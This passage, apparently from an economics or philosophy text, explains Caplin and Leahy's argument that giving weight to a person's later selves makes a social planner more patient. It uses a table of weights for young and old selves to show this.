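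### Later selves and past consumption

Economists also have to decide whether a person's later selves may judge what her earlier selves did. They usually evaluate a lifetime spending plan by the preferences of the self who makes it. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argue in *The Social Discount Rate* (2004) that those preferences need not be the right standard, even if the person keeps to her plan as Strotz's consistent planner does. By keeping to it, her later selves agree only about the spending still to come. They can't change what she has already spent, so their choices don't reveal what they think of it.

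Suppose a young woman counts a pleasure in old age half as much as the same pleasure in youth. For her old self to agree with the whole plan, she too would have to count the pleasures of her youth twice as much as those she is having now. Few people think like that. An old woman is more likely to care less about past pleasures than present ones, or not to care about them at all. This is what happens if we give her two selves equal weight:

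| | Weight of pleasure in youth | Weight of pleasure in old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 1 | 0.5 |
| Old self who does not care about the past | 0 | 1 |
| Average of these two | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Old self who cares half as much about the past | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of this old self and the young self | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The young self counts a pleasure in old age half as much as one in youth. If the old self doesn't care about the past, an average that weights both selves equally counts old age one and a half times as much as youth. If she cares about the past half as much as the present, the average counts both periods equally. With weights of 0.8 for the young self and 0.2 for an old self who ignores the past, a pleasure in old age counts three-quarters as much as one in youth, which is still more than the young self gave it. Any weight for the old self raises the importance of old age,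 unless she values past pleasures at least twice as much as present ones.

Caplin and Leahy conclude that a planner who gives weight to later selves should generally be more patient than people are when they choose for themselves, and that governments should favour more future-oriented policies. Their argument also applies to the long-run criterion, which corrects only present bias. The young woman has no present bias and never breaks a plan, yet her old self could still complain that she spent too much.

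It is not obvious how much this complaint should count. The old woman has already had her youth, so she gives up nothing by wishing she had saved more, just as the young woman gives up little by neglecting an old age decades away. Caplin and Leahy's argument requires only that later selves get some weight, but how patient the planner should be depends on how much they get, and the selves will disagree about that too. Researchers can't infer from choices how much people care about their past pleasures, so they would have to ask. The old woman may be right that she should have saved more, or she may have forgotten how much she enjoyed spending the money.
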